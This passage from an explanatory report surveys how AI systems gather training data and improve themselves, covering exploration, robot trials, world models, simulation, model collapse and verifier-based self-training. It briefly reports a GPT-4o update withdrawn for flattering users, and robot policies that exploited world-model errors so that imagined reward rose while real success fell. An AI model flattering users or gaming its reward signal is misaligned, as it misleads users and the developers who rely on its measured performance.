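Jiang describes pretraining as a large upfront "exploration tax." In his view, a model without pretraining would hardly ever find a good answer to reinforce, and a small model that trains on a larger model's worked answers benefits from the larger model's exploration. By extension, human writing can be seen as the record of a very long exploration phase. People tried things for centuries and wrote down some of what they learned, and a model learns from that writing before anyone has decided what tasks to give it.

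This is an interpretation rather than a theorem, and the comparison is weak in important ways. Jin and colleagues' algorithm seeks out every state that it can reach reasonably often. Human writers wrote about whatever seemed useful or interesting and left out most of their failed attempts. In that respect, human text is closer to the doctor's records than to the product of systematic exploration. It also tends to describe actions rather than record them. A repair manual may include an instruction to tighten a bolt firmly, but it doesn't include how much force the mechanic used or what happened each time it was too much.

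In other ways, text is better than reward-free experience. It contains solutions, explanations and people's opinions about what is worth doing, so a model doesn't have to work these out from a neutral record of events. Pretraining also teaches a network which situations resemble one another, which the theory of linear environments assumes the system already knows.

The knowledge a system starts with also limits its later exploration. The essay *reinforcement learning agency and taste* argues that pretraining sets a ceiling that models struggle to exceed, although the experiments in the previous section suggest that easier tasks and partial rewards can sometimes raise it.

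### Which approach do current systems use?

Today's leading models use both approaches. In pretraining, they learn from data that people have already collected. In reinforcement learning, including online RLHF, they explore as they go, because each update uses the current model's own attempts.

But developers still decide in advance where most of this exploration takes place. Jiang distinguishes choosing "worlds", such as mathematics problems or copies of office software, from choosing paths within them. People build or select most of the worlds, and models find their own paths through them, mostly by sampling from their usual outputs.

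AI systems can take over some of that selection. Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach (2025), in *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement*, trained models to improve their own earlier answers. The method saved past attempts as new starting points and favoured those where the model's rollouts had the most varied scores, since these offered the most to learn. Training on more tasks can also make a difficult one learnable. In a preliminary test, a 7-billion-parameter model couldn't learn one machine-learning task when trained on it alone, but succeeded when trained on two others at the same time. All of these tasks still came from problems and scoring rules that people had supplied.

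Online exploration gives a language model much less information than pretraining does. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information from an hour of reinforcement learning than from an hour of pretraining. This is a good reason to get broad knowledge from existing text and save reinforcement learning for skills text doesn't teach well.

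Models can also explore through in-context learning, though what they learn lasts only for the session. *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* found that, in a simple test environment with a hidden rule for earning rewards, leading models gathered information almost as efficiently as possible.

Learning permanently after release is called continual learning. It is difficult partly because training a network on new material can damage its older skills, and partly because a model that changes every day needs constant testing. Companies therefore usually keep a released model's parameters fixed and use some of the data from its users to train a later version, so the exploration happens in rounds.

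The rounds can be short when feedback is quick. In September 2025, the coding company Cursor described how it trained its autocomplete model on whether programmers accepted or rejected its suggestions. Releasing a new version and collecting enough data for the next update took about two hours. This worked because the model was handling over 400 million requests a day and each one soon got a clear response from the programmer.

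Training on user feedback can also make a model behave worse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people too much. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed. People noticed the flattery within days, but if a model gave bad advice about designing a bridge, users might rate that advice highly for years before anyone discovered the mistake.

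## How many real-world trials does it take to learn how the physical world behaves?

A robot can learn one narrow task in an unchanging scene with a few hours of practice or less. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn from experience, describes a method that raised success on four real tasks from about 30% to 90% within 200 attempts. With another method, a robot could plug in a USB connector 99% of the time after half an hour of practice. Such robots usually start with a pretrained policy or human demonstrations, and a person often takes over when they make mistakes.

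Learning many tasks takes far more trials, and so does showing that a robot is reliable. If a robot succeeds in 20 out of 20 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. One system in the survey succeeded in 1,000 out of 1,000 trials, which lowers that limit to 0.3%. To show that a machine fails less than once in a million attempts, its makers would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

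### What a physical trial costs

An AI system that rewrites a program can test many versions at once and delete the bad ones. Luo and colleagues compare this with the position of a robot:

| | Digital system | Physical system |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the outcome | Tests, scores or AI judges | Sensors, people or learned detectors |
| Cost of trying a change | Computing | Computing, robot time, resets, wear and supervision |
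| Undoing a mistake | Restore a saved copy | Restore the software, though damage may remain |
| Starting again | Launch a fresh process | A person or a second policy may have to reset the scene |
| Changing conditions | Tasks and tools change | Objects, calibration and hardware change too |

A robot that knocks a block behind the table can't try again until somebody fetches the block. Its gripper also wears down with use, so the hundredth trial differs slightly from the first. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds that a robot gets only a partial and noisy record of what happened, so researchers have to repeat trials to find out whether a change helped.

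Checks that use cameras and AI models to tell whether an attempt succeeded are often wrong. Luo and colleagues cite a benchmark in which the best of 13 AI detectors reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. Suppose a detector is right 77% of the time on each, and the robot succeeds in one attempt out of ten. In 1,000 attempts, the detector would pass 77 real successes and 207 failures, so nearly three-quarters of the "successes" the robot then learned from would be failures.

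Some of the delay comes from computing rather than physics. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested one of OpenAI's leading models as a robot controller. Luo and colleagues report that on a real humanoid robot, the model's deliberation took up about 90% of each run, and one trial lasted over an hour. Faster models would remove much of that delay, but they would not prevent the motor overheating that ended trials on other robots.

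### Can AI systems run the trials themselves?

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie et al., 2026) gave AI coding agents control of real robot experiments. People first helped the agents write programs that keep the robot within safe limits, reset the scene and judge each attempt. The agents could not change these programs afterwards. They then worked without human help, reading research papers, editing the robot's training code, running it on the robot and studying the logs. In one task, the robot had to insert a pin into a 4-millimetre hole 50 times in a row.

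The agents reached a 99% success rate on several tasks, where success meant that the robot completed the task within eight tries. In an earlier test, the agents used simpler methods, writing control programs instead of training a network, to make the robot push a T-shaped block into a target position. All three agents solved this task in simulation, but two failed on the real robot, where friction and the movement of the block vary from trial to trial.

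Adding robots made the work faster but less efficient. Eight robots, each with its own agent, cut the time for the block-pushing task from about five hours with one robot to two, but total robot time rose from about 5 hours to 16. The agents spent more of their time reading one another's work and less running experiments, and their token use rose sharply with eight robots.

In *ENPIRE*, AI agents improve the procedure that trains a robot, but this doesn't show that the agents get better at improving it. Luo and colleagues propose two tests of whether an AI improver gets better at its task. The first checks whether knowledge from earlier repairs helps the improver design better training procedures for new failures. The second checks whether it can then use that knowledge to produce a better version of itself. Both tests need to compare the improver with and without the new knowledge, because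 any gain might otherwise come from extra data or a better starting policy.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a robot that performs better from one whose way of learning has improved. None of the physical studies it surveys has isolated a gain due to recursion. Zhou and colleagues reached the same conclusion using a definition of recursive self-improvement that also requires gains across several tasks.

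The test would not take very long. Luo and colleagues estimate about 1,200 practice attempts for each repetition, excluding resets and final evaluation. At two minutes per attempt, that is 40 hours of robot time. Building up the history of earlier repairs would take longer, because each entry needs at least one round of learning with physical trials. So evidence is probably lacking both because this work is new and because the trials are slow.

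### Practising inside a world model

A robot can learn more from each real trial by using its attempts to train a world model, practising in that model, and then returning to the real task for fresh data. The method described earlier, which uses a few large rounds, works this way. Many recent world models predict the robot's next camera images, and a reward model scores the simulated attempts.

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *World Model for Robot Learning* that predicted video has to respond correctly to the robot's actions, not just look plausible. If the gripper closes a centimetre to the left of a cup, the predicted cup should stay where it is.

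Errors build up because each prediction becomes the starting point for the next. Suppose that every step adds a new error e and multiplies the existing error by g. After H steps, the total error is

e × (g^H − 1) / (g − 1)

If e is 1 millimetre and g is 1.1, the error is about 2 millimetres after two steps, 57 millimetres after 20 and more than a metre after 50. If g is below 1, for instance because a funnel guides a peg towards the centre, the error stays small however long the rollout is. Real tasks include both kinds of step. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (Lu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) points out that accurate predictions over a short period don't guarantee good behaviour over a long one, and the way errors can grow from step to step is one reason why.

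Developers can limit the damage by starting from a real recorded situation and imagining only a little way ahead. RISE, a system described by Luo and colleagues, stops after two imagined interactions. But the policy then gets no imagined practice at anything that takes longer.

A policy can also learn to exploit the world model's mistakes. In PlayWorld, practice inside a world model raised the success rate on a real robot by up to 65 percentage points, depending on the task. With further practice, the reward inside the world model kept rising while success on the real robot fell. OpenAI's experiments with reward models, described earlier, showed the same pattern, and the remedy is again to collect new real data.

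### What WorldSample saved

*WorldSample* (Xue, Xu et al., 2026) tested how much a world model could reduce the real-world practice a robot needs. The experiments used one robot arm with two cameras, and each task began with 20 human demonstrations. The comparison method was reinforcement learning on the real robot, with a person stepping in to correct the robot.

WorldSample kept the real practice and added imagined variations on it. For each stretch of a real attempt, the system changed the size of the robot's movements by up to 20% and added a little random noise. A world model predicted the resulting video, and a reward model labelled it a success or a failure. The researchers capped the share of imagined data at 30% and used less of it while the policy was uncertain.

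| Task | Success with real practice only | Success with WorldSample | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a toaster button | 84% | 95% | 30 → 24 minutes |
| Inserting a block | 63% | 95% | 60 → 30 minutes |
| Picking out one object among several | 66% | 95% | 75 → 50 minutes |
| Placing an object in a container | 55% | 84% | 110 → 100 minutes |
| Moving a ring from one pillar to another | 10% | 42% | 140 → 120 minutes |
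| Average | 56% | 82% | 83 → 64 minutes |

The average number of training steps fell by 59%, from 56,000 to 23,000, but training time fell by only 23% because each step took nearly twice as long. Training time is the better measure of what the robot and its supervisor cost. In the insertion task, a person was still correcting the robot for 24% of its running time, compared with 27% without the imagined data.

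Imagined data was much less effective without the rules on how much to use and how to balance successes with failures. Insertion reached 86% success and took 69 minutes, longer than with real practice alone.

The most informative result is that the world model improved far more from training on the robot's own rollouts than on the human demonstrations. The researchers measured how closely its predicted video matched the real video in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which 10 more decibels means a tenfold smaller squared error. The model scored 8.5 before any training on this robot, 10.3 after training on the demonstrations, and 28.4 after training on the rollouts. The demonstrations reduced the squared error by a factor of 1.5, and the rollouts reduced it by a factor of nearly 100.

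Demonstrations show an expert succeeding in a narrow range of ways. They contain few of the slips, misses and recoveries that make up much of a learner's experience. The comparison favours the rollouts, because the test clips were held-out pieces of rollouts, and it doesn't separate the effect of the kind of data from the effect of the amount. But a policy that is still learning needs accurate predictions of those mistakes and recoveries.

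A larger test of world models gave similar results. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, trained six models on expert demonstrations of 50 simulated tasks, then compared their predictions with the simulator's output for 1,750 sequences of actions. All six made larger errors on actions that the experts had not taken. In some predicted videos the robot arm blurred or disappeared, while others looked convincing but showed the wrong movement. Training on a wider range of actions helped. One model's error score, which includes a penalty for unusable video, fell from 7.1 to 3.7 centimetres.

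Xue and colleagues also tried a method that trained the policy almost entirely on imagined rollouts. It averaged 69%, compared with 56% for real practice alone, though training took about nine hours. It still needed real trials, because its world model had already learned from the robot's real rollouts. WorldSample handles one task at a time in a nearly fixed scene. The reduction in real trials would be far more valuable if one world model could serve hundreds of tasks, but the experiment does not test that.

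### How far can simulation replace robot data?

Programmers can also write a simulator by hand from the known laws of motion, so it needs no robot data to begin with. Thousands of simulated robots can practise at once without breaking anything. But friction, soft materials and contact between objects are hard to simulate exactly.

For some tasks, simulated demonstrations are nearly as useful as real ones. *Zero-HLM* (2026) trained a humanoid robot to walk to objects and handle them. The robot succeeded in 43.3% of real trials after training on 100 simulated demonstrations per task, compared with 46.7% for 100 real ones. With 800 simulated demonstrations, it succeeded in 66.7%. The gap was larger when the researchers moved the robot's starting point or the objects, with 69% success from the 800 simulated demonstrations and 23% from the 100 real ones. A simulator can easily vary these conditions,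 whereas a person would have to record new demonstrations for each arrangement.

Other results are less impressive. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) used about 800 simulated demonstrations per task and no real ones, and achieved an average success rate of 35%. In *AffordSim* (2026), the best of five policies succeeded in 25% of real trials. It put a banana on a plate in four trials out of ten but hung a mug on a rack in only one. These figures are imprecise because each task had only ten trials. But the tasks had the same order of difficulty in simulation, so poor simulation was probably not the only reason the policy usually failed to hang the mug.

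*MolmoB0T* (2026) is more optimistic about simulation. Its policies learned from 1.7 million simulated demonstrations and then handled unfamiliar objects on real robots without further training. It concludes that the main barrier is a lack of large and varied simulations, rather than an unbridgeable gap between simulation and reality. This is plausible for picking things up and opening drawers, but a simulator can only include effects that somebody knows how to model. It is therefore least reliable for new materials and processes, which self-improving AI systems would most need to learn about.

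### Learning from video of people at work

People handle objects all day, and recording them with head-mounted cameras costs much less than collecting data with robots. Software tracks each person's hands and converts their movements into approximate robot actions. Researchers train a model on this video and then adapt it with a smaller amount of robot data.

*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) tested the effect of increasing human video from none to 7,831 hours in five stages, while keeping the robot data and the number of training steps the same. Success on four real tasks rose at every stage and had not levelled off by the end. Each stage had only 80 real trials, so the overall trend is more reliable than the difference between any two stages.

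Other studies measure how well a model predicts actions, which is a less direct measure of real performance. In *HumanScale* (2026), prediction error fell steadily as video increased from 100 to 5,000 hours. *EgoScale* (2026) used more than 20,000 hours and also found gains in real dexterity. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) reports a log-linear trend in its prediction error, meaning that each tenfold increase in video produced about the same improvement. It also reports that in *HumanScale*, human video could work better than the same number of hours of robot data.

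The largest experiment comes from a technical report on a system called Dyna-2, summarised in *ZEGO* (2026). Increasing the video from 1,000 to a million hours raised the average score on 14 physical tasks from 20% to 53%. A million hours is about 500 years of full-time work, and about 270 times the size of Ego4D, a large public collection. If the gains were even, each tenfold increase added 11 percentage points. At that rate, reaching 90% would take more than 2 billion hours. A projection that long is unreliable, but it suggests that developers will need to use video better as well as get more of it.

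Like a written manual, video leaves out how much force people use, and a robot hand has different joints and skin from a human hand. This is probably part of the reason robot data is needed at the end.

### Robots that learn in service

Robots that already do useful work can collect experience without an experimenter for each trial. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots shared one policy, which learned first from expert demonstrations and then from the robots' own work. For each kind of failure, the system looked for successful attempts that could help correct it.

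On a phone-packaging task, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, so failures became about 12 times rarer. On five tasks, the final policies succeeded 93.3–99.2% of the time on robots that had collected none of the data. A fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, or once every 35 hours per robot. The other robots kept working, so faults took up only 1.3% of total robot time.

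Fleets are therefore a good way to make a common task reliable. They are less suited to learning a new one, because nobody will deploy a robot that almost always fails. The first policy in this experiment already succeeded four times out of five. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) aims to train one general policy from a fleet's experience across many tasks. Luo and colleagues report that its sixteen robots still relied partly on human interventions.

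More experience doesn't always help. Luo and colleagues cite a study in which data that robots collected on their own brought modest gains that soon levelled off and sometimes reversed. In another study, two specialist policies had both learned to pick up a cube perfectly, and each supplied 200 successful attempts to train a separate general policy. One general policy succeeded in 30 out of 30 trials and the other in only 16. The more successful policy's training data included recoveries from awkward positions that the general policy would itself get into.

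### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are one of the longest-running attempts to teach machines to act in an uncontrolled physical environment. In 2004, the US defence research agency DARPA held a desert race of about 140 miles, and no vehicle got further than 8 miles. Five vehicles completed a similar course the next year. Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, began in 2009 and opened a driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix in 2020.

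Self-driving cars could handle ordinary traffic long before they could carry passengers without a human driver. Most of the remaining work concerned rare situations, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand or a mattress on the motorway. A car may drive for years without encountering a particular one. Simulation helps because engineers can replay one real near-miss with thousands of changes in speed and position. But they can only simulate situations that someone has already encountered or thought of.

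Proving that a driverless car is safe takes even longer than teaching it to drive. Kalra and Paddock at the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are at least as safe, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and ten thousand cars would take about six weeks.

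Less serious accidents are more common, so it takes fewer miles to measure how often they happen. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million driverless miles and found two injury claims, compared with an expected 26 for human drivers. This is convincing evidence about injuries, but it can't establish whether driverless cars also reduce deaths.

Self-improvement would make this kind of proof harder to keep up to date, because the evidence strictly applies only to the software that drove those miles. If an AI system rewrote the software every week, engineers would have to argue that the old evidence still applied, or rely on simulations whose accuracy they had checked against real accidents.

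Driving also shows that more data doesn't guarantee success. Waymo launched a driverless service years before Tesla, even though Tesla had data from far more miles of driving. Waymo used more sensors and detailed maps, and it limited its cars to certain areas, which reduced how much the system had to learn.

### Experiments that intelligence cannot hurry

Some experiments are slow because the process they study is slow. Mice live for two or three years, so a test of whether a drug extends their lives takes about that long. In 2009, the Interventions Testing Program of the US National Institute on Aging reported that rapamycin extended the lives of mice that started taking it at 20 months. Researchers can't run the same experiment in people within an ordinary career. The proposed TAME trial of the diabetes drug metformin would instead follow about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years and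 record when they develop diseases of old age.

A larger trial can be faster, up to a point. Suppose that a drug reduces the risk of death by 20%. By a standard formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting this needs about

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 0.8)² = 630 deaths

About 2% of 70-year-olds die each year. If a trial of a drug meant to reduce deaths needs to record about 700 deaths, it would take roughly three and a half years with 10,000 people of that age, or about four months with 100,000. This assumes the drug works from the first day. If the benefit takes ten years to appear, the trial has to last at least that long, however many people enroll.

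Researchers can also measure something that changes earlier, such as a chemical marker of ageing in the blood. Greater intelligence could help most here by finding markers that predict the outcome well. But improving a marker doesn't always improve the outcome. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. A large trial then found that two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate. Researchers therefore have to check a new marker against the slow outcome at least once before relying on it, and may have to check it again for a new type of drug.

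Automated laboratories remove the delays caused by human working hours. In 2020, Burger and colleagues at the University of Liverpool described a mobile robot that ran 688 chemistry experiments in eight days. An algorithm used the results so far to choose each batch, and the robot found a mixture six times as good at producing hydrogen from water as the one it had started with. The robot worked through the night, but each reaction took as long as it would have for a human chemist.

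Automation also shifts more of the difficulty to checking the results. In 2023, a laboratory at Berkeley reported that its robots had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and argued that the automated analysis had misidentified many of the materials and that none was new.

Parallel experiments can replace sequential ones only when there are few possibilities. To find the best of 1,000 temperatures, a laboratory could run all 1,000 tests at once. With ten ingredients at ten concentrations each, there are 10 billion combinations, so the laboratory has to learn from one batch before choosing the next. The time each batch takes then limits how fast it can learn. *E. coli* bacteria can divide every 20 minutes, but the bacteria that cause tuberculosis take most of a day. An advanced computer chip spends around three months in the factory, which allows about four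 rounds a year if each design depends on tests of the last. Better predictions could reduce the number of rounds, and a faster manufacturing process could shorten them, but engineers would first have to run physical experiments to develop that process.

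## Which training data can AI systems make for themselves?

AI systems can turn computing power into training data when something reliable can check their work. The basic method has three steps:

1. A model makes many attempts at each task in a large set.
2. A verifier rejects the attempts that fail.
3. Developers train the model on the attempts that passed, then repeat the process with the improved model.

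*Success Can Still Fail* (Ng and Dodgson, 2026) names two early examples of models training on their own output. STaR, from 2022, trained a model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning led to the right answer. ReST-EM later applied a similar method to mathematics and programming.

A model can learn from its own output because the verifier adds new information about which attempts are correct. If a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, the verifier removes the other 90%. A model that learned to imitate the remaining attempts perfectly would solve the problem every time.

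Finding a success that occurs once in 1,000 attempts provides about 10 bits of information, while a person's choice between two answers provides at most one. But a success that is half as common takes twice as many attempts to find and provides only one more bit, so the number of attempts needed per bit rises quickly as tasks get harder.

Harder tasks also need a more accurate verifier, because when a model rarely succeeds, the wrong answers that pass can outnumber the correct ones, as in the robot example earlier. If a verifier accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, about half of the accepted answers are correct when the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, but only about 9% are when it succeeds once in 1,000.

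Models can write the tasks too. Liu and colleagues describe Absolute Zero, which generates reasoning problems and checks the answers by running code, and R-Zero, which trains one model to write problems and another to solve them.

### How AlphaZero learned without human games

The best-known historical case of an AI system making its own training data is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, starting with random moves (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

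AlphaZero's neural network took in a position and produced a probability for each move and a prediction of the result. Before each move, the program ran 800 simulations of how the game might continue, concentrating on moves that looked promising or that it had rarely explored. This search usually found better moves than the network did alone. When the game ended, the rules determined the score: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then moved the network's probabilities towards the search's choices and its predictions towards the actual result, and the improved network made the next search stronger.

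AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. A person playing ten games a day would need 12,000 years to play that many. After four hours, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, and it later lost none of the 100 games they played. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the training games and only 64 chips, of a newer type, to train the network on them.

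Three features of chess made this possible. The rules are exact, so AlphaZero could calculate the position after any sequence of moves and didn't need a learned world model. Each trial required only computing power. There was never any doubt about the result of a finished game, so the data couldn't contain mistaken judgements of it. Self-play also kept the difficulty about right, because the opponent was always as good as the learner.

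### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is now the strongest example outside games. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows logically from the ones before. An AI system can use it to check attempted proofs without human labels or physical trials, just as it can use the rules of chess to score games.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The proof shows that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can lead to infinite speeds within a finite time, even if the fluid starts at rest and only a smooth force acts on it. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and OpenAI said that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million.

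OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the agents built on their own results. Nearly 100 of them first spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, and proved that these equations can break down too. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group of agents and pass them on. The work on Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion tokens.

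GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it, which Scientific American reported "all but guarantees its correctness". Nobody had to label anything or run an experiment with a real fluid, and a developer could add such a proof directly to a model's training data.

But the agents had human work to draw on. People had stated the problem, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Live Science credits two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, with the approach of applying a smooth outside force. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had already used it on the Euler equations, and Buckmaster asks whether OpenAI's models benefited from drafts he had put into Codex. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before its release, but can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products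 helped improve the models.

The example also shows the limits of proof checkers. OpenAI says the proof was translated into Lean after the agents had found it, so they must have relied largely on their own judgement during the search. Lean also checks only whether a proof establishes the given statement. Somebody still has to check that the statement means what mathematicians intended, and decide which theorems are worth proving.

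### What goes wrong without a check

If each new model is trained on unfiltered output from earlier models, it can inherit their mistakes and add its own. Researchers call the resulting decline "model collapse."

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, demonstrated model collapse with a 125-million-parameter language model. They trained the model on Wikipedia text, had it generate an artificial data set of the same size, trained the next model on that, and continued for nine generations. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real text. When later generations saw no real text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also saw a random 10% of the original text, and trained for longer, performance got only slightly worse.

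When AI models train on text written by earlier models, rare features of the text disappear first. Suppose that an idiom appears in one sentence in 1,000, and that each model trains only on 1,000 sentences written by the previous one. Even if every model perfectly reproduces the frequencies in its training data, the idiom has a 37% chance of being missing from the first batch. No later model can learn it once it is missing, so the chance that it has disappeared rises to 84% after ten generations. Real models also make errors in fitting the data, which can make the loss worse.

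The experiment probably exaggerated the problem AI companies face. The researchers generated text with beam search, a method that favours likely continuations and tends to reduce variety. They also did not remove bad output, and in the harsher version they discarded all the real data, which no company has reason to do.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested what happens when developers keep the old data as they add data generated by models. They trained small language models on simple children's stories and had each model write new stories to train the next one. Later models got worse when the new stories replaced the old ones, but did as well as the first model or slightly better when the researchers added the new stories to the existing ones.

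They also explained the difference mathematically with a simple model that fits a straight line to noisy data. If new data replaces the old in each round, every round adds the same squared error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulates, the newest batch makes up 1/i of the data by round i, so its random errors move the fitted line only 1/i as far and add 1/i² as much squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64. The table shows the approximate error, with the first model's error set to 1.

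| Data used in each round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model's output only | 10 | 100 | Grows without limit |
| Latest model's output only, but more of it each round | 2.9 | 5.2 | Grows without limit |
| All data so far, including the original | 1.55 | 1.63 | At most 1.64 |

The middle row is important because it shows that having more data isn't enough. The original data has to stay in the mix.

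Later work mostly supports this conclusion. *Context Collapse* (2026) strengthened the proof for this kind of model, showing that keeping all the data prevents collapse almost surely as well as on average. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) found that error can still rise from one round to the next while staying below a fixed limit. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on accumulated data, the models kept the main differences between faces but no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) showed that groups of models that learn from one another can collapse in ways that a single model with enough real data usually would not. This could matter if companies train on web pages that other companies' models generated.

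AI companies can therefore avoid collapse fairly easily, but that only stops their models from getting worse. For models to improve, the new data has to contain something the old data lacked.

Even data checked by a good verifier doesn't guarantee progress. Ng and Dodgson trained a 7-billion-parameter model to clean up files on a computer. An attempt succeeded if it removed at least 5% of the disposable files, left protected files alone and kept the system usable. In each round, they started again from the same base model and trained it on up to three recent batches of successes, plus 500 fixed examples.

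With ordinary training, every run stopped between rounds 6 and 8, because the models no longer succeeded often enough to provide data for the next round. The model reached an average success rate of 92.3% after ten rounds with another training method, which gave less weight to words to which the model assigned a low probability and penalised it for moving away from the base model.

The failures were partly due to the training method. After six rounds, a method that used only the weighting had a success rate of 22.2%. Training on the data from those runs with the better method raised the success rate to 66.8%. The results cover one task and one small model, but they suggest that a company could mistake a poor training method for a shortage of data.

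Self-training can also stall because a model stops trying new things. *WebEvolver* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how agents that learn to use websites from their own successful attempts come to rely too much on familiar routes. The researchers trained a world model of the web and used it to generate more varied practice, which improved performance by about 10% over an earlier self-training method. But the agent's own base model judged which attempts succeeded, so mistakes it couldn't recognise could still enter the training data.

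### Which tasks are cheap to check?

How much useful data AI systems can make for themselves depends on what it takes to find out whether an attempt succeeded.

| Task | What decides success | Cost of checking one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Winning at chess | The rules | Almost nothing |
| Proving a formal statement | A proof checker | Little, once the proof is in the right form |
| Speeding up a program | Tests and a clock | Seconds or minutes of computing |
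| Building a financial model | A reference solution or rubric | Little, after an expert has prepared it |
| Writing code for a shared project | The people who maintain it | Some of an expert's time |
| Choosing a research direction | The results of the research | Weeks or months of work |
| Raising money for a company | Investors' decisions | Months, with few second chances |
| Treating Alzheimer's disease | Clinical trials | Years and many patients |

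For the first three, AI systems can generate almost unlimited practice once someone has written the rules or tests. The financial model needs an expert only at the start. For the others, every check requires people's time or a change in the world.

A task can become easier to check. Expert reviewers may need months to check a long mathematical proof, but mathematicians have spent years building Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and its library of results. AI models have learned to translate new proofs into Lean. Better tests could also make parts of engineering easier to check. It is harder to see how anyone could build a quick test for whether investors will trust a particular founder.

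### Going beyond the best human data

Making data may get harder as AI systems improve, even where the data is easy to check. Davidson of Forethought describes a "human-quality ceiling", roughly the best data that developers can easily get from human experts or from things people have made.

Developers can extract good training data from skills people already have and difficult work they have already done. They can filter out poor web pages, or pay experts to demonstrate what they know. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. Mechanize, a startup that builds training environments, asks models to reproduce complex software that people have written.

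Above the ceiling, AI systems have to make better data than any that exists. Davidson suggests two ways to do this. The first is to let a model think for much longer than usual, train it to reach the improved answer quickly, and repeat. AlphaZero was trained in much the same way, with its network learning to produce immediately what had previously taken 800 simulations. But its training also used the result of each game to correct errors. Without a similar check, a model that thinks for longer may only become more confident in a mistake.

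The other way is to create tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. In calculus, for example, a program can generate a complicated function, find its derivative almost instantly, and give a model the derivative to work backwards to the function. The program can check any answer by differentiating it, even if no person could have found it.

Davidson expects construction to be harder than extraction, which would slow progress when AI systems pass the ceiling. He still expects progress to continue, because reinforcement learning already produces better data than people can in some fields. He also expects it to keep accelerating, because the extra difficulty should slow each later step by about the same proportion.

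Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months. If constructing data makes each take 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months. Progress is slower, but each improvement still takes a third less time than the one before.

The argument depends on the extra difficulty staying about the same. If it grew by half with every step, successive steps would take 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4 times as long as they originally did. Each would then take 18 months, and progress would no longer accelerate. This could happen if better work is harder to judge, which seems unlikely for formal proofs but plausible for research ideas. The TASTE experiment described earlier suggests that AI systems are already weak at judging research ideas.

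Davidson also notes that data in many areas has been approaching the ceiling for some time. If AI progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. This is useful evidence about the approach to the ceiling, but weaker evidence about fields where AI systems would have to go far beyond it without an easy way to check their results.

### Reed's case for learning in the real world

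In *The Goodhart Singularity* (May 2026), Tom Reed argues that automating AI research will not quickly produce an AI system that is better than people at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed thinks that AI systems improving themselves inside a data centre would get better at tests of running a company or designing a drone, but not much better at actually doing either. His argument has four main premises.

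Reed thinks AI models become good at whatever they practise, rather than drawing on a single general intelligence. He cites Mechanize's account of its work, in which an engineer spends a week building an environment to correct one weakness observed in a leading model. He argues that if reinforcement learning taught skills that transferred widely, AI companies should have been able to show this by now.

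The best reply is that practice on one task can help with others, and a better learning method might make it help much more. In the key-and-hammer puzzle described earlier, a model learned to switch tools on a rule where it had never tried switching. But the nine rules in that puzzle were almost identical. Davidson also thinks reinforcement learning currently generalises poorly, so he and Reed mostly agree on this point about today's models.

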